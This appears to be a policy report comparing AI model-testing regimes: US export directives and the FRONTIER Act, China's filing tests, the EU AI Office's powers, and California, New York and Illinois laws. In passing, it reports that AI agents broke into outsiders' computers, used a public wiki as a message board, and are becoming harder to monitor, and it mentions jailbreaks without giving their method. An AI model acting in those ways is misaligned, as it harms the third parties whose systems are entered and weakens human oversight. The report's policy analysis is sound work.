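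If every developer in turn argues that its model adds little to the risk from models already on sale, the small increases can add up. Suppose the best model on sale completes 20% of a set of cyberattacks, and a new model may go on sale if it adds no more than five percentage points. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the best model completes 70%. No developer has broken the rule, but officials might never have allowed a single release to raise the figure from 20% to 70%.

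Under this argument, developers also benefit from releasing second, because the first company to offer a dangerous ability adds a lot of risk, while competitors who follow with the same ability add almost none. Open-weight models make this worse because nobody can withdraw them. British testers found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, so if only added risk counted, Anthropic could now sell Mythos 5 to everyone. That may be right, since defenders would gain a strong tool and attackers already have Kimi. But a cheap, polished service with hundreds of millions of users could still give the ability to people who would never set up a 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves.

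Officials could address this by comparing new models with those from a fixed date as well as with the latest ones. They could, for instance, allow five points over the best current model but no more than 20 over the best model of January 2026. In the example, developers would use up the 20-point allowance after four releases, and officials would then have to decide openly whether to raise it.

They could also leave closed models out of the baseline and count only models that nobody can recall, since the risk from those remains whatever the government does. A government that can restrict Fable 5 can also restrict GPT-5.5, so the existence of GPT-5.5 is a reason to look at both.

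The FRONTIER Act weighs a model's total risk instead. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, developers must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This stops small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. But nobody has a good way to compare faster software development with a small chance of a blackout, and a developer with a very useful product could justify a lot of danger.

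A government deciding whether to restrict one company's model should judge it by marginal risk, because restricting one of several equivalent products is unfair and achieves little. But a mandate also needs a fixed limit that applies to every developer, because marginal risk is a poor test for deciding how dangerous the products on sale should be allowed to become.

Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks scores each one on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, judging by Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

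### What a fair procedure needs

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders contrast with the June directive. The right-hand column is based on a summary of the bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

| Safeguard | June 2026 directive | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | None for AI models | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Reasons | No specific details, according to Anthropic | Written basis for every order |
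| Chance to fix the fault first | Unclear; about 90 minutes to comply | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90 for a final order |
| Conditions for lifting it | None stated in advance | Stated in the order, and binding on the Secretary |
| Challenge | No special procedure | A hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then federal court |

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the directive before a House committee in July. He testified that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from other departments, and that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Speed is an advantage of a private letter, but in June it meant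 that the State, Defense and Energy departments had no formal chance to catch a mistake.

Publishing criteria need not take years. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce, once it has identified the technical features that concern it, could list them in an existing category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know what to measure before they release a model.

A developer's right to respond matters most when a test is faulty. The developer may know that the test harness broke one of the model's tools, or that a rival product gives the same output. The developer should see the failed tasks and the records of the model's attempts, and have perhaps five working days to respond. The testers need a deadline too, because a backlog could otherwise prolong a "temporary" restriction.

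After a developer fixes a flaw, testers should repeat the original attack and try variations on it, since a developer can easily train a filter to recognize one prompt. They should also count how many harmless requests the new filter blocks. A filter that blocked every question about software would stop Amazon's technique but make the product useless to programmers.

### How much secrecy is justified

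Some findings have to stay secret. Publishing a working jailbreak would let others copy it. Details of how Mythos got into classified systems would help foreign intelligence services do the same, and a public ranking of the best hacking models would help criminals choose one. If officials published the exact tasks behind a threshold, developers could train their models to score just below it.

These reasons justify hiding the method and the targets, but not the existence of a restriction, its general grounds, or the conditions for ending it. They are even weaker reasons for withholding details from the developer, which already has the model and is usually best placed to fix it. In his letter about CAISI, Senator Budd asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd).

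If findings are classified, a few of the developer's engineers and lawyers could hold security clearances and review the evidence on the company's behalf. Federal judges already read classified material privately in some national security cases. If the scheme used cleared outside experts to inspect its secret tasks, those experts could also advise the judges, because few judges could tell a serious exploit from a trivial one.

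*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, also proposes letting Congress override a restriction. This check would be weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President could veto.

### Favouritism and the advantage of size

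The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the directive. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had been open about his disdain for it. Even so, the Center for American Progress concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

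The evidence of a political motive is mixed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, which suggests that officials were divided. Amazon, whose report started the episode, sells its own AI models but is also a large investor in Anthropic, so rivalry is not an obvious explanation.

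CAISI's role is harder to reconcile with the official account. When the House committee asked who had assessed the models, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Either CAISI held this view of the old safeguards before 12 June and the government overruled its own testers, or it reached the view later and officials acted before they had its full assessment.

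The administration can influence CAISI through appointments as well as by asking its staff for informal reports. In April, it dropped the center's director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, within days. A Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

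Secret decisions about early access invite another kind of abuse. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a President naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic one. Under an unpublished framework, nobody outside would find out. Critics on the right have similar concerns. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that laboratories would constantly have to worry about the next "creative" use of the law.

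Some protections would be easy to adopt and would leave a record, though they would not stop a determined President. Graders could score a model's output without knowing which company made the model. The testing agency could log every contact from the White House about a pending result and give the log to Congress. A decision to restrict a model could require two signatures, one from the head of the testing agency certifying the measurements and one from the official who chooses the response.

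Large companies have a less obvious advantage in the staff and computing power they can devote to testing. During the review of GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington and kept them there to answer officials' questions, Axios reported. OpenAI had also spent 700,000 GPU hours attacking its own model, which at an assumed $2 an hour comes to $1.4 million for computing alone. Anthropic has promised the government dedicated teams and a share of its computing power. A laboratory with 20 employees can offer nothing similar, and its models will wait longer for approval if officials come to expect such help.

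The same large firms are drafting the standard for judging jailbreaks. They know the subject best, but they may choose measures that suit products with expensive filters. A government could reduce their advantage by publishing its test software, assigning its own engineers to small developers, and giving open-weight developers and independent researchers a vote on the standard.

### What a pass means afterwards

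A developer whose model passes will want to cite the result in court if someone later uses the model to do harm. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. Congress can give stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's claims under state law, because Congress had written a clause overriding state requirements for medical devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug's federally approved warnings.

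A testing mandate should specify which approach it takes, and immunity would be a bad choice. Passing a hacking test doesn't show that a chatbot gives safe medical advice, so it shouldn't protect the developer from a patient's lawsuit. Immunity would also give companies a strong motive to lobby for an easy test. An executive order probably couldn't block state claims anyway without a statute behind it.

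A bad test result also affects the developer's liability. If officials privately warn a developer about a fault and it releases the model unchanged, it can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen the resulting harm. But a victim would need to learn of the warning, and classification might prevent that.

The public may also read too much into a pass. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The public learned of CAISI's praise for the safeguards from Anthropic's own announcement, and NIST lists no CAISI report on Fable 5 that readers could use to check it. An endorsement like this can damage the agency's reputation if the product fails. The Federal Aviation Administration's reputation suffered after it certified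 the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months.

Officials could instead publish the test date, the model version, and which dangers they did and did not test for. A customer choosing a model for a hospital would then know that it had passed a hacking test in March and that the government had not checked its medical advice.

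## Compulsory rules in China, the European Union and US states

In China, officials test a generative AI service by asking it questions before the public can use it, mainly to check the political content of its answers. The European Commission can order a developer to open a model for testing, but it had not announced any such order by early December 2026. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but leave testing to the developers.

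### How a service gets permission to launch in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures cover any company that offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model only for its own work is exempt, however capable the model is.

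A provider must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Officials apply this description broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The process has five main steps:

1. The company tests its own service, or hires an outside firm to do so, and writes a security assessment report.
2. It sends the report to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the rules its staff follow when they label training data.
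3. Provincial officials review the documents and put their own questions to the service, using an account that the company gives them.
4. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the national office in Beijing for a second review.
5. The regulator adds the service to a public register, and the company displays its filing number to users.

A company that builds a product on a model already on the register needs only a simpler local registration, so most small software firms avoid the full assessment.

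The process can take months. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that officials had carried out the audit in a conference room at its office. The company failed the first time and was given no clear explanation, so it asked its competitors what to change, and it passed on the second attempt.

### Question banks and pass marks

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements for the assessment in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. The "T" marks it as recommended, but companies have little choice but to follow it because officials judge their filings against it. For the assessment, each company builds three banks of questions and draws a sample from each bank.

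| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content acceptable? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the service refuse what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The content questions must cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group is violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and the second is discrimination. The other three are commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and inaccuracy in fields like medicine. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other risks needs at least 20.

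Companies must also check their training data. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

Together, the two refusal tests prevent a company from passing just by blocking every sensitive subject. A service that refused every question would pass the first test but fail the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes.

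The samples are rather small for such exact pass marks. A service that would refuse 93% of all the questions it should refuse has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% on a sample of 300. If the company ran the test ten times with fresh samples, it would have about a 65% chance of passing at least once. The officials' own questions give some protection against this, but requiring companies to report every run would be better.

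### What China's system shows about a common standard

The register held 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, or about 20 a month. It held 346 by the end of March 2025 and has kept growing. CAISI, by comparison, completed about two evaluations a month.

The Chinese tests are much cheaper to run than a thorough hacking test. If a service answered all 1,600 sampled questions, using 1,000 tokens per exchange at $2 per million tokens, the test would cost about $3. A thorough hacking test could cost up to $71,000 at the same price per token. A person who spent two minutes on each of the 1,000 content answers would finish in about 33 hours. China has shown that a government can hold hundreds of providers to one written standard when the test consists of short questions and the companies do most of the work. This is only weak evidence that a government could do the same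 with tests in which an agent works for hours.

The companies also don't all take the same test. The minimum test sizes and pass marks are the same for everyone, but each company writes its own questions, and one company's may be much easier than another's. The register doesn't include scores, so outsiders can't use it to compare services.

The tests also leave out most of what worries American officials. They include no hacking tasks, no measurement of how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, and no scenarios in which an agent might misuse its tools. The 2024 requirements recommended that companies watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but set no test or pass mark for these dangers. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights, although the filing standard does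 not call for this.

The filing rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they may not apply to publishing weights. CAISI's jailbreak results are therefore limited evidence about the Chinese system, because CAISI tested bare weights rather than a filed service.

The regulator can still inspect a service after its launch and make the provider explain where the training data came from. If the service produces illegal content, the provider has to stop it, retrain the model and report the problem. Officials can suspend a provider that fails to comply, and they can have a foreign service blocked.

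An American government could copy the filing procedure and the paired refusal tests but not the political questions, because the First Amendment would almost certainly prevent it from making approved opinions a condition of release.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger powers to examine a model's dangerous abilities. It applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke. All these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

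Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can contest this. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. The Commission can therefore cover a small but dangerous distilled model if it has evidence of what the model can do.

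The developer does the first round of testing. It must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

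The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can then check the developer's work. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German trade report, goes through the main powers:

- **Article 91:** Officials can demand documents and other information.
- **Article 92:** They can evaluate a model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it.
- **Article 93:** They can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
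- **Article 101:** The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with €50 billion in annual sales could therefore face a fine of €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine companies for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, if the documents the office has obtained are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Either way, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The article does not set up routine tests before release, so a developer that answers every question well might sell a very capable model in Europe without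 an official ever testing it.

Once officials decide to test, however, they can ask for almost any kind of access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists access to the source code, weights and computers that host the model. Officials may inspect and change the system's state while they use it, and may ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. The order must set a deadline. It may also specify how fast the model has to run, so that a developer can't comply by providing a connection too slow for a long test.

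The regulation also lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, so that test questions don't leak to the developer. This power is useful, but if the model stays on the developer's computers, officials have to trust that the logging is off. For secret questions, they would do better to demand the weights and run the model themselves.

Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must look at the expert's contracts with the developer and its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice. These rules would catch many of the conflicts of interest that arise when AI companies hire their own evaluators.

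In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the evidence. The American directive of June 2026 gave Anthropic no comparable chance to respond.

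### The first months of European enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. These now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted, while the package was still being negotiated, that this delay did not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93. The detailed rules on access entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

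The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security and how much access they gave outside testers. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already talking closely with them.

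After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into other organizations' computers, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

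In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

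By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. The testing seems to rest on the companies' cooperation rather than on Article 92. Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could compel it, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

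Four months is too short to call the European powers a failure, especially since officials usually ask for documents before they test and, as the title of that article indicates, only 40 of the AI Office's staff work on AI safety. But those months do show that a power to test doesn't produce tests by itself. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, a group of civil society organizations and researchers made a similar complaint, objecting that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results, and to move from requesting information to running evaluations.

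The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the companies' test accidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open. The exemption makes sense for an experiment in a sealed environment, but it is much harder to defend once an agent has broken into someone else's computers, and harder still if customers can already use the same model.

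OpenAI filed a report under the Act after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. This suggests it took the duty to report seriously, though a company may file as a precaution without accepting that the law applies. An American mandate could avoid the dispute by stating that accidents during tests count whenever they affect outsiders.

### State laws without state testing

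California's law, SB 53, is a compromise that followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, which would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and the legislature passed SB 53 to carry it out. An analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047.

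California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those that have over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they use outside evaluators. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

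A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* notes that New York has adopted a similar law.

California can penalize a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published promises. If a company's framework commits it to a month of hacking tests before each release, it has to run them. But the state prescribes no test or passing score, so a company that promises less has fewer obligations.

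The duty to report incidents also has a large gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it, unless the incident met another part of the definition, such as the agent deceiving its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

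New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has passed a similar law, S.B. 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Some state rules also provide for outside audits of a developer's compliance, but state officials don't test the model.

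The think tank considers compulsory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a particular hacking test into a statute, but a weaker one against government testing, since an agency can replace its tests every few months without a new law.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 paper by Ziosi and a dozen colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a way to produce evidence for later policies. Developers have most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own precautions, but it also gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California office that receives incident reports.

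The word "verify" overstates what SB 53 so far allows. State officials can compare a company's claims with its incident reports and with what employees tell them, but the law gives them no right to run the model. If a developer reported a low score on a set of hacking tasks, officials could not repeat the test with a better harness. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

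ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues more bluntly that, without stronger requirements for outside verification, officials may end up enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for false claims about test results, which are hard to detect from documents alone, but less so for a missing framework or a late report, which officials can easily spot.

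Other states may copy the approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Under a federal testing mandate, testers could first read the claims in a company's published framework, then choose the most important ones and try to reproduce them.

### Existing rules compared

No existing system combines the three things a full American mandate would need: routine testing before release, as in China; rights of access, as in the EU; and a direct test of dangerous abilities.

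| Who is covered | Who tests | What is tested | What happens on failure | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China:** generative AI services for the public that could influence opinion | The company, then provincial officials | Mainly political and other content, refusals and training data | No filing, so no lawful public launch; suspension is possible later | 346 services filed by March 2025 |
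| **European Union:** general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | The developer; the AI Office or its experts if they decide to investigate | Systemic risks, including hacking, weapons and loss of control | Orders to reduce risks, restriction, recall, and fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information since August 2026; no Article 92 evaluation announced by early December |
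| **California:** developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer and any evaluators it hires | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses | Up to $1 million per violation of the law or of the developer's own framework; no fixed score to fail | In force since January 2026; frameworks and incident reports, but no state tests |
| **New York and Illinois:** developers of the most powerful models | Developers, with outside audits in places | Severe risks, under developers' own frameworks | Penalties for breaking the law; no state-run test to fail | Both laws enacted; New York's starts in January 2027 |
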